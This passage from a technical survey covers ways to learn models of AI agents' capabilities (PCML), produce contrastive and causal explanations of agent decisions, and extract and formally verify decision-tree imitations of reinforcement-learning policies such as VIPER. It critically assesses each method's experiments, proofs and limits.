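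With more capabilities, and several outcomes for each, there are too many sequences to check them all. PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. It simulates sequences in the two learned models, without running the agent, and spends most of its effort on those that have already led to disagreement. In each state s, the search picks the capability c with the highest value of

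Q(s, c) + κ √(ln N(s) / N(s, c))

Q(s, c) is the estimated disagreement that follows from using c in s, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, and N(s, c) is the number of times it chose c there. The second term is large for capabilities the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling on one branch too early. The constant κ, which is √2 in the experiments, balances the two terms.

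The search has two versions. PCML-E computes each model's full probability distribution over states and measures disagreement by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of states. PCML-S follows one randomly drawn state at a time and scores a point when it reaches a state that is possible under only one of the models. If the agent reaches that state in a real test, the other model must be wrong.

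Each search runs 1,000 simulations and produces a policy, which the agent carries out 25 times. A policy can use up to 20 capabilities in a row, so a single query may require 500 capability executions, each of which can take the agent many steps. The next query usually starts from a state that the last one reached, preferably one with few observations so far.

### What the proofs establish

Bramblett and colleagues first prove two properties relative to the data collected so far. A model is sound if every transition it allows has occurred in the tests, and complete if it allows every transition that has occurred. The pessimistic model is both. The optimistic model is complete but not sound, since it allows success in states that nobody has tested. (The printed theorem calls it sound, but the proof establishes completeness.)

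These properties concern the data. Results about the agent require the assumption that the vocabulary can express its true behaviour. Under that assumption, a finite set of transitions is enough to make the two models agree. If the data also include every possible outcome in every state, the shared model allows exactly the transitions the agent can produce. With unlimited samples, the variational distance falls to zero.

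The condition that every outcome has occurred is essential, because two models can agree while both omit a rare outcome. An outcome with a 1% chance of occurring in each run has a 78% chance of not appearing in 25 runs (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78). A user who stops testing once the models agree could therefore miss a rare but dangerous side effect. More generally, *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* shows that black-box tests can't always certify a rule that has to hold in every case.

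The convergence proof also assumes a separate estimate of the probabilities for each state, while the method estimates one set for each group of states. Suppose cleaning works 90% of the time on a dry floor and 10% of the time on a wet one, and changes nothing when it fails. The same two effects occur on both floors, so PCML puts them in one group. With equal numbers of tests on each, the model gives a success rate of 50% for both, and further tests won't correct it. The proof holds only for agents whose probabilities are the same throughout each group.

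The assumption about the vocabulary is also hard to meet. In one experiment, the vocabulary records the agent's position only as a quarter of the grid. If the agent's success depends on its exact cell, the learned probability is an average over the cells where the tests happened to start, and the agent's actual chance of success could be quite different for a user who starts it in another cell.

### The agents and the accuracy of their models

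The experiments cover agents of very different kinds:

| Problem | Agent | Task |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | GPT-4.1-mini, a language model | cross a 7 × 7 grid with two locked doors, a key and lava |
| SayCan | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that picks from a list of robot skills | move four blocks and a cup on a simulated table |
| Rendered Blocksworld | Phi-4-multimodal-instruct, a model that takes images and text | rearrange three blocks shown in a picture |
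| Overcooked | a policy trained by reinforcement learning | collect ingredients and prepare dishes |
| Blocksworld and other planning benchmarks | LAO*, a search algorithm for uncertain outcomes | reach a given goal |

The true probabilities of these agents are unknown, so Bramblett and colleagues estimated the variational distance from samples. They ran each agent through a thousand episodes of 10 to 30 capabilities, ran the learned model through the same sequences, and compared how often each transition occurred. They averaged over every transition that appeared in either set of runs.

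The baseline used the same learning method but chose its tests at random, in sequences of 30 capabilities. PCML-S's final distance was about 60% below the baseline's on MiniGrid and about 20% below it on SayCan. On Overcooked, PCML-E did better than PCML-S, and its final distance was also 60% below the baseline's. On Blocksworld, random testing needed 19 times as many capability executions to match PCML. On Rendered Blocksworld, whose agent behaves very erratically, PCML did better than the baseline early on but then stopped improving.

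These results show that the tree search is worth running in most of the problems, since it is the only difference between PCML and the baseline. They are less informative about how good the models are, because a distance 60% below that of a poor model can still be large, and the paper gives the absolute values only in graphs. It also doesn't compare PCML with QACE or any other learner.

The measure also penalises wrong predictions less when the agent is erratic. Suppose an agent has ten equally likely outcomes in some state, and a model predicts ten different ones. Each of the 20 transitions contributes a gap of 0.1, so the distance is only 0.1, although every prediction is wrong. If the agent is deterministic, a model that predicts the wrong outcome has a distance of 1. The distances for the SayCan agent and for a more predictable one are therefore not comparable.

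Before measuring the distances, the researchers also removed rules under which the agent never achieves its intent and capabilities it never achieved, to focus on what the agents can do. The reported distances therefore don't cover the rules that predict certain failure, although a safety check depends on knowing where an agent will fail.

Learning took a long time, with a time limit of three hours for Overcooked, twelve hours for MiniGrid and two days for everything else. PCML could stop earlier if 20 queries in a row produced nothing new. Bramblett and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, or five times for MiniGrid, SayCan and Overcooked.

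### What the models revealed about the agents

The learned models describe several behaviours that a user would be unlikely to guess. The MiniGrid agent gets the blue key, which lies in the south-west of the grid, in 80% of attempts that start in the north-west, but fails when it starts near the key. It reaches the north-west in only 10% of attempts, and on the way it tends to pick up a key and open a door that it doesn't need.

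The SayCan agent puts the green block on the yellow one in about 6% of attempts. In 40% it picks up the whole tower instead, and in many others it knocks blocks down or takes them apart. The learned model contains these frequencies but not their cause. Bramblett and colleagues explain that the robot's object detector often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together. All the language models in these tests are small, and larger ones may well have higher success rates and different weaknesses.

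When the user asks the LAO* agent to place block A, it always puts the block on C if C is clear, and on B otherwise. The tests never show A going onto B while C is clear, so the model does not include that outcome. A user reading the model could conclude that the agent cannot do this, when it is only breaking ties in a fixed way. Bramblett and colleagues describe separating preferences from real limits as an open problem.

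They also tried to shorten the models. In an earlier version, the entries had placeholders, like those for Link. The error rose sharply because the MiniGrid agent behaves differently in situations that look alike when described in the vocabulary. It can pick up the key from some quarters of the grid but not from others that are connected in the same way. The current entries therefore name particular objects and places, which makes them more accurate and more numerous.

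PCML returns the pessimistic model, which is safer for planning because it doesn't predict success in untested states. A planner could use it to send the MiniGrid agent for the key from the north-west rather than from nearby, but the paper doesn't test this. A low average error wouldn't guarantee good plans, because a planner picks the sequence with the highest predicted chance of success and so tends to rely on entries where the model overestimates the agent.

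The paper also does not include a user study like the one Verma and colleagues ran on the entries for Link. Each of those entries had one precondition and one deterministic effect. PCML's entries give several conditions per capability, each with its own outcomes and percentages, and it is an open question how well people can use them to predict what an agent will do.

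## Answering "why not this plan?" with a partial symbolic model

PCML needs hours of testing to describe everything an agent can do, but a user may only want to know why the agent ignored an obvious shortcut. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for answering such questions one at a time. The user proposes an alternative plan, or foil, and the system explains in the user's own concepts why the foil fails or costs more than the agent's plan. The system learns only the precondition or costs needed for the answer.

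### A shortcut through a skull

In one screen of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player's character starts on the highest platform and must reach a key. The agent's plan is to go down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and walk to the key. A user asks why the character doesn't walk left instead of jumping.

The system runs the foil in a simulator until an action fails, either by killing the character or by having no effect. In this example, the first action to fail is "move left" when the skull is directly to the left. The simulator shows that the action fails but not which feature of the situation is responsible, and replaying the failure for the user may not reveal this either.

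To find the cause, the system uses a vocabulary of concepts, as iCaML does, but it tests for each concept with a classifier trained on example states. Sreedharan and colleagues use ten concepts for this screen and add the negation of each, such as "no skull on the left", for a total of twenty.

The missing precondition must be a concept that is false in the failing state. Ten of the twenty are false there, one from each pair. The system then takes random walks from states in the plan or the foil, so that the samples stay close to the situation in question, and tries "move left" in each sampled state. Whenever the action works, every concept that is false in that state drops off the list. A simplified run with four candidates might look like this:

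| Candidate precondition | Sample 1: just past the skull, "move left" works | Sample 2: on the top platform, "move left" works |
|---|---|---|
| No skull on the left | true | true |
| Skull on the right | true | false, eliminated |
| On a ladder | false, eliminated | |
| On the rope | false, eliminated | |

The user learns that "move left" failed because the action requires there to be no skull on the left. If the list of candidate concepts becomes empty, the vocabulary doesn't contain the cause, and the system can ask the user for more concepts. However, if the true cause is missing but an irrelevant concept happens to be true in every successful sample, that concept stays on the list and the system wrongly gives it as the explanation.

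### Computing confidence when classifiers err

A single classifier error can eliminate the right answer. This happened in the *Montezuma's Revenge* tests with some of the less accurate classifiers, so Sreedharan and colleagues replaced strict elimination with probabilities.

Let q be the current probability that a concept is a precondition of the failed action, and p the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true. Suppose the action works in a state where the concept is true. If the concept is a precondition, it had to be true there. If it isn't, the method assumes that it is true there as often as anywhere else, which is with probability p. With a perfect classifier, Bayes' rule then gives

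q_new = q / (q + p × (1 − q))

One such observation raises the probability from q = 0.5 to 0.91 for a rare concept (p = 0.1), but only to 0.51 for a common one (p = 0.95). "No skull on the left" is a common concept because the skull is usually somewhere else.

For an imperfect classifier, the calculation uses the probability of each reading instead. Suppose the classifier is right 99% of the time, p is 0.95, and it wrongly reports a skull on the left in a state where "move left" works. If "no skull on the left" is a precondition, this reading has a probability of 0.01. If it isn't, the probability is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.059. The error lowers q from 0.5 to about 0.14, but the system drops a concept only when q falls below 0.01. About 35 correct readings bring q back to 0.5, and this classifier gives 99 correct readings on average for every wrong one, so q recovers if the concept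 is a precondition.

### Foils that work but cost more

A foil may also succeed but have a higher cost than the agent's plan. In the same example, Sreedharan and colleagues add an "attack" action not in the original game. The agent's whole plan costs 20, while attacking the skull costs at least 500.

The other test game, Sokoban, is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one variant, every action costs 1, except that a push costs 10 while a switch is off. Suppose the agent detours to the switch and finishes in 14 steps, and the user proposes going straight to the box, with five moves and three pushes. The user's plan costs 5 + 3 × 10 = 35.

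For each step of the foil, the system looks for a concept that is true at that step and has a high minimum cost, which is the lowest cost it has seen for the action in any sampled state where the concept is true. If these minimums add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan, the system gives them as the explanation, for example that a push with the switch off costs at least 10. If they don't, the system tries pairs of concepts, then larger sets. The minimums depend on the samples, so if the random walks miss a state where the switch is off and a push costs less than 10, the stated minimum is too high.

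### Accuracy in the two games

Sreedharan and colleagues tested four foils in *Montezuma's Revenge* and one in each Sokoban variant. For Sokoban, they asked 13 graduate students to play and list relevant concepts. They kept 18 concepts for the switch game and 32 for a game in which pushing from certain cells costs more. The classifiers averaged more than 99% accuracy in every game, and the search found the expected precondition or cost for every foil.

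The confidence values are less useful. For the three *Montezuma's Revenge* foils on the first screen, confidence in the correct concept reached only about 0.5, although the system had eliminated all the others after about 100 samples. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute this to how common these concepts are. The formula also updates each concept separately, so eliminating the alternatives doesn't raise the probability of the one that remains. They intend the system to withhold answers below a confidence threshold, and a threshold of 0.9 would have withheld all three correct answers.

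The tests also favoured the method, because the researchers wrote the plans and foils themselves and chose the concepts for *Montezuma's Revenge*. The results show that the search works when the vocabulary contains the concepts the explanation needs. The explanation describes the game rather than the agent's reasoning. "There is a skull on the left" would be an equally good objection to the foil no matter which agent made the original plan. It explains this agent's choice only if the agent reasons correctly from the same model of the game, which Sreedharan and colleagues assume.

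### What the user studies measured

In the first study, participants saw a foil with two explanations and chose the more useful one. For failed actions, 19 of 20 preferred the missing precondition to a plain statement of which action failed and where. For costs, the alternative was a list of each step's exact cost. The main text reports that 16 of 20 preferred the concept-based explanation, but the appendix gives 14. In a two-sided test, 16 of 20 would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01), but 14 would not (p ≈ 0.12).

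The second study measured whether explanations helped people play. Participants had three minutes to solve a Sokoban game. Pushing the box with the switch off ended the attempt. After each such failure, one group read the missing precondition, and the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influence a neural network's output. The 23 people who read preconditions took 44 seconds and 36 steps on average, while the 25 who saw saliency maps took 134 seconds and 53 steps. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 and 0.038).

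The saliency map was a weak baseline for a sentence that gave the solution, because it highlighted the switch without showing what to do with it. The study also tested people's understanding of the game rather than their ability to predict the agent.

### Explaining an agent with a causal graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) did test prediction. Its agent used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to learn a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine state variables.

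The explanations come from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The researchers draw the graph by hand and label each arrow with the action through which the cause has its effect. For example, the number of workers affects the number of supply depots through the action "build supply depot". Depots and barracks affect the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. Regression on the agent's recorded experience then estimates the size of each effect.

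Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The system compares the current state, which has one depot, with a state where building barracks would be the best choice, which has three. It keeps only the difference between the two states and adds the goal at the end of the causal chain. It then answers that the agent needs more depots so that it can destroy more units and buildings.

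Madumal and colleagues first checked whether the graph's equations could predict the agent's next action. Accuracy was about 95% in StarCraft II but only 57% for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous actions the method can't represent well.

They then divided 120 people into four equal groups. Everyone watched clips of the agent playing, and three groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, with two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". The average scores out of 16 were:

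| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal graph did significantly better than the last two conditions. The more detailed one did not, so adding detail brought no measurable benefit. The gain over no explanation was 2.4 points, on a test where someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups.

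The hand-drawn graph is the method's main weakness, because any mistake in it carries over to the explanations. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns the arrows from data instead, although experts still choose the variables. For each pair of variables, a statistical model estimates how one affects the change in the other while the remaining variables stay fixed. The graph includes an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. This approach assumes that no hidden variable influences both variables in a pair.

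In MicroRTS-Lite, a small strategy game, the learned graph correctly predicted the agent's action 86% of the time, compared with 80% for a decision tree (a flowchart of simple tests). In the much simpler CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the decision tree was more accurate, at 94% to the graph's 91%. Zhang and colleagues tested only states in which the graph had an arrow leading to the action, so these figures exclude states where the graph offered no explanation.

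Zhang and colleagues also asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen next in MicroRTS. All eight answers were correct with the causal graph, compared with four of eight without it, even though participants without the graph could look back at earlier states and see how much each feature contributed. They call this study exploratory, and eight answers per condition are too few for a firm conclusion.

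### Correcting only what the user has wrong

Users often already have a model of the agent, and it may be wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as correcting the user's model just enough for the agent's plan to make sense, meaning that the plan is optimal in the corrected model.

One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block to another place, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. The user thinks the robot can move at any time, so the tucking looks pointless. The explanation only has to tell the user that moving requires a tucked arm.

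This explanation can stop working when the user learns more. Suppose the user later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it. The user now expects a separate crouching step, and the robot's plan looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which must remain sufficient whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, this explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

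To find the shortest explanation, the algorithm starts from the user's model and tries corrections until the plan becomes optimal. To find a lasting explanation, it starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of differences it can safely leave out. In a block-stacking benchmark with ten differences between the models, the shortest explanations needed two or three corrections and the lasting ones three to five. In one set of problems, finding the shortest explanation took 2 to 19 seconds when the models had three differences, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they had ten.

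The researchers simulated the users by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model. Real users don't supply a complete PDDL model of their beliefs, and they may not find the best plan even with a correct model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that several explanations can tie for shortest, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

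Newer systems try to work without a complete user model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to infer the relevant difference from the user's question and the robot's own data. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) also allows that the robot may be wrong, and updates either model through dialogue. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead leaves the user's model alone. The planner treats the user's suggestion as an extra constraint and makes a new plan that respects it, so that the user can compare it with the original.

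### Right about one step, misleading in general

A partial model can give a correct answer and still leave the user with a false idea of how the task works in general. In the Sokoban game, the switch turns on when the player steps on it and turns off the next time they do. A player who has learned only that pushing requires the switch to be on may cross it twice and not understand why the next push fails.

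Sreedharan and colleagues' system also names just one missing precondition, even if there are several, because research on human explanation suggests that people prefer selective answers. A user who fixes that one may then find that the plan fails because of another. Participants in their first study rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.2 to 3.5 out of 5, and a few wanted to know more, such as which actions would have worked.

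Adding every missing fact to the answer would eventually turn it into a full model. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that an accurate symbolic model always exists for a finite set of states and actions, but their proof gives each state its own concept, so the resulting model would be unreadable.

Global descriptions can mislead too. Zhang and colleagues produce one graph for all the recorded games and a local graph for each moment. Suppose extra workers help the agent build barracks early in a game and hinder it later. The global graph would have no arrow from workers to barracks because the effect has no consistent sign, even though workers matter throughout. The local graphs would show the arrow, with a sign that depends on the moment.

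### Longer answers are not always better

A language model can answer a wider range of questions than a fixed template, but it may get the facts wrong. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the search tree of an agent that crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. If the tree contains too little information about the user's alternative, the system runs more simulations from that point.

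In a test with 21 questions, 15 answers mentioned all the evidence that the researchers looked for. They did not test the answers on users, and an answer can mention all the evidence and still be wrong. Their sample answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. The agent chose to move left, which has a risk of 58.4%, so the first figure makes the rejected action look safer than the chosen one.

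*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied agents that programmers build from explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. Answers to "why X instead of Y?" were significantly shorter than answers to "why X?", and there was some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers and trusted the system more when given them. But there was no clear benefit to giving an explanation rather than none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

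## Decision trees that imitate deep reinforcement learning policies

A decision tree describes a whole policy, whereas each explanation in the previous section covers one decision. The reader starts at the top node, which compares one feature of the state with a threshold, and follows the matching branch to the next node. The leaf at the end of the path gives the action. The three-rule model of the maze robot is a tree with five nodes, of which two are tests, for A and B, and three are leaves.

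*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to choose the same actions as a neural network trained through reinforcement learning. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted to prove that a policy is safe, which is much easier for a tree than for a network. Other researchers have since used VIPER to make policies readable.

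### Why the expert's own traces are not enough

The simplest way to train the tree is to record the expert's states and actions and fit the tree to them. This works as long as the tree stays in states like the recorded ones, but it will eventually make a mistake. Even a tree that errs in only 1% of steps has a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without an error (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A mistake can take the tree to a state that the expert never visited, where it has no training examples and is likely to make more mistakes.

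*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the usual remedy, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The tree controls the agent, and the expert labels each state the agent reaches with the action it would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the earlier examples, trains a new tree on all the examples, and repeats.

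The one-rule model of the maze robot, which always goes forward, agreed with the robot in 18 of the 20 steps on the usual trip, but in only 7 of the 20 steps when the model was driving. When DAgger combines the two sets, "forward" is correct in 25 of the 40 examples. The next tree can improve on that by adding tests for the dead end and for A.

DAgger needs an expert that can respond in any state the tree happens to reach, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough.

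### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues use a simple corridor to show that an imitator can agree with the expert more often than another and still score less. In a version with nine cells on each side of the start, the expert goes left for eight cells and then turns down to collect 30 points. The right-hand end has a reward of 29.5 points. An imitator that always goes left agrees with the expert in nine of its ten steps, but it misses the turn and scores nothing. One that always goes right agrees only in its last step and scores 29.5.

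VIPER therefore gives each state s a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the expert from then on. V(s) is the total future reward if it follows the expert from state s onward. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the future reward the agent loses by taking the worst possible action in s instead of following the expert. VIPER draws training examples with probabilities proportional to these weights and passes the examples to CART, a standard algorithm for building decision trees.

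In the cart-pole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns one point for each step the pole stays up. When the pole is upright, a push in the wrong direction is easy to correct and might reduce the agent's score by 0.01 points on average. When the pole is about to fall, the wrong push might reduce it by 5 points. If the data contain each state once, VIPER draws the state with the falling pole 500 times as often as the one with the upright pole.

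Now suppose the upright state occurs 100 times in the data and the dangerous one only once. Their total weights are 100 × 0.01 = 1 and 5, so the dangerous state still makes up five-sixths of VIPER's training examples. If the tree is too small to get both states right, plain DAgger produces a tree that errs in the dangerous state, because that causes one error instead of 100. VIPER produces one that errs in the upright state, because those 100 small errors lose 1 point in total, while the single large error would lose 5.

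VIPER's weight can overstate how bad a mistake is when there are more than two actions. If the tree picks an action nearly as good as the expert's, VIPER still penalises it as if it had picked the worst one.

VIPER also requires more than black-box access to the expert. DAgger can run on the expert's actions alone, but VIPER needs the expert's estimates of future reward, which only some networks compute. For networks that output only a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of these probabilities instead. The weight then reflects how strongly the network prefers its chosen action, which is only an indirect sign of how much reward a mistake would lose.

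Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward an imitator trained with these weights can lose, but the proof doesn't cover decision trees, because the underlying theory requires a convex error function, which trees don't have. The evidence for VIPER is therefore experimental. In each round, the algorithm runs the latest tree, collects the expert's answers, draws a weighted sample and trains a new tree. At the end, it keeps the tree that performs best. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents that act at the same time.

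### The trees for Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for four tasks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Property they checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (the maximum) | 21 | robustness in five states |
| Toy Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent | 31 | 250 (the maximum) | 250 | never misses the ball |
| Cart-pole, while moving to the right | 3 | 200 (the maximum) | 200 | pole stays up for ten steps |
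| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | none |

The network for Atari Pong took screen images as input, but the tree took a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. So here too, someone had to supply a vocabulary, in this case the features that the tree could test.

The weighting made the trees much smaller. To reach the maximum score of 21 in Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, about a tenth of the 7,967 that DAgger needed without weights. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger without weights needed 3,459. VIPER's tree therefore had to be about six times as large to gain the last point. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are still not the best possible for their size.

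The cart-pole tree has one test and two actions, so anyone can read it. The Pong tree is much harder to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that one can always trace the rules behind an action in a VIPER tree, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. As with a full table of the maze robot's policy, a reader can look up a single action quickly (in about nine comparisons if the tree is balanced), but must read all 385 leaves to get an overall picture.

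### How to prove something about a tree

Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of states and assigns them all the same action, so a program can analyse the whole region at once, even though the region contains infinitely many states.

In toy Pong, the tree must never let the ball past the paddle. The board is 20 units high, and the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to travel down and back up. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, it will keep returning, and the paddle will never miss. Bastani and colleagues wrote this condition as a formula and had Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, search for a starting position that violates it.

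Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. This flaw had not appeared in 50 test games, in which the tree achieved a perfect score. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix it either by adding a node that chooses a safer action in this situation or by making the paddle slightly longer. After each repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

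For Atari Pong, the researchers had no model of how the game responds to actions, so they could not prove anything about winning. Instead, they checked the tree's robustness, meaning how far the numbers in a state can change before the tree picks a different action. This took less than three seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool for verifying networks, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The network Reluplex checked was not the one used as the expert.

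They also tried to prove that the cart-pole controller is stable, meaning that it brings the pole back to upright and keeps it there. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because a perfect score requires only that the pole doesn't fall. The researchers then trained another tree on a conventional engineering controller instead of a neural network, and proved that this tree is stable close to the upright position.

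### What a proof covers when the tree is deployed

A proof about a tree applies only if that exact tree controls the agent. It then holds for every run that meets its assumptions, including runs that nobody has tested. The cart-pole proof covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step task. It assumes that the run starts with the cart nearly still and the pole nearly upright, with each of the four state variables between −0.05 and 0.05. It also assumes that the cart follows a linear approximation of its physics, which is accurate only while the pole stays close to upright.

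In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined how much the last restriction matters. They trained new cart-pole trees with VIPER and with a method that trains trees directly, and selected three of each that had almost perfect scores. Their verifier starts with a box that contains all the starting states. The thresholds in the tree cut this box into pieces, each with a single action. The verifier computes which states each piece can reach in one step, checks whether they include a failure, and repeats. It rounds the pieces up to slightly larger boxes, so a "safe" result is a proof but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm.

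All six trees passed for the first ten steps, but none passed for 200, and one passed for only 27. The researchers confirmed the problem for two of the VIPER trees by finding actual runs in which the controller failed. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of catching such a failure, so an almost perfect score is very little evidence that rare failures are absent.

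König and colleagues also used the failures to improve the trees, by retraining them from states shortly before each failure. In cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps they could prove safe from 64 to at least 93. None of the trees could be proved safe for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500. Results were better in a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. In 53 of 60 runs, retraining produced a tree that provably reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position.

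Retraining is reasonable if the tree will replace the network, but not if the tree is meant to describe the network, because a retrained tree no longer learns from what the network does.

### What the proof says about the original network

If the network stays in control, a proof about the tree does not show that the agent is safe unless there is also a bound on how much the two differ. In toy Pong, the original network did not fail from the starting position where the tree missed the ball, so the tree had a flaw that the network lacked. The network could also fail where the tree does not, and Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether it fails from some other position. Their proof for the repaired tree doesn't change that.

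Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, derive a bound of the kind that is needed. Their agents are simulated drones that search a grid for targets and must not collide. Suppose the tree and the network disagree in a share ε of steps, and a run lasts H steps. As long as the two agree, they produce the same run. An accident that happens only under the network therefore requires at least one disagreement, and the probability of that is at most H × ε. This gives

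P(accident with network) ≤ P(accident with tree) + H × ε

The trees for a team of five drones had a fidelity score of 97.9%, so ε is 0.021, and a run lasts up to 200 steps. The bound on the probability of an accident is then more than 4. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To keep the added term below one percentage point, the tree and the network could disagree in no more than one step in 20,000, a fidelity of 99.995%.

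Farooq and Iqbal therefore tested the networks directly in 10,000 simulated runs. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of runs, close to the 0.3% they had calculated from the trees. Agreement was weaker for other outcomes, such as finding all three targets, which the drones did in 48.2% of runs under the networks, compared with the 43.8% calculated from the trees. The simulations provide evidence about the networks, but they did not require the trees, and like all sampling they can miss rare failures.

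*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a neural network into a decision tree that is equivalent to it, so any proof about the tree also holds for the network. The conversion requires access to the network's internals, and an equivalent tree may still be too large to read.

### When fidelity and task score come apart

The corridor example shows that an imitator can agree with the expert almost everywhere and still score nothing. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, from October 2025, reports a similar gap between agreement and score in two Atari games. The games are MsPacman, in which the player collects pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, and RoadRunner, in which a bird flees from a coyote and picks up seed.

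The method first reduces each screen to 16 numbers. It then computes Shapley values, which estimate how much each number contributed to the network's choice of action. It sorts the states into groups with similar contributions, one group for each action, and looks for states on the border between each pair of groups, where the policy is likely to switch actions. An earlier version of SILVER inferred the correct action from the groups, which becomes ambiguous with more than two actions. The new version uses the action the network chooses, as DAgger does. Finally, the method fits a simple model, such as a decision tree or a logistic regression, to the border states and the network's actions. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the 16 numbers for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

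In MsPacman, a logistic regression trained to imitate a network chose the same action as the network in 82.9% of states but played badly. In RoadRunner, a tree that agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states scored slightly higher than the network did.

The paper doesn't investigate the reasons, but two are plausible. The disagreements in MsPacman may occur where mistakes do serious harm, for example next to a ghost. Many disagreements in RoadRunner may not matter, because several of the game's 18 actions may have much the same effect in a given situation. The fidelity score counts a different action as a full error even when it is harmless.

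A tree with low fidelity can still replace the network as a readable policy if it plays well, but it can't reliably predict what the network will do. The RoadRunner tree is wrong about the network's next action nearly half the time, and its high score measures only how well the tree itself plays. Methods that train a tree directly for high reward, as *SPOT* (2025) recommends, may produce better controllers than VIPER, but they don't produce models of an existing agent.

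The SILVER trees are also harder to interpret than their size suggests. The MsPacman tree begins by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and nobody knows what feature 12 stands for. A person can follow the branches to an action without learning whether the agent is reacting to a ghost or a pellet. In the paper's study, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning used this tree to work out actions in four game states. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, so the study tested whether people can follow the tree, not whether the tree helps them predict the network's actions.

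### Cutting a tree down to a readable size

A tree that is too large to read may contain many branches that hardly matter. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a paper from August 2026, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves that imitate networks in ten control tasks, and compare three ways of pruning them:

- **Depth pruning** cuts off everything below a certain level and replaces each lost branch with its most common action.
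- **Impurity pruning** turns a node into a leaf if nearly all the training examples that reach it have the same action. The measure is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of examples with action k. For a node with 95% "left" and 5% "right", this is 1 − 0.9025 − 0.0025 = 0.095.
- **Adaptive pruning** runs the tree, counts how often it uses each node, and tries to remove the least used ones.

After each edit, the program merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action. This makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

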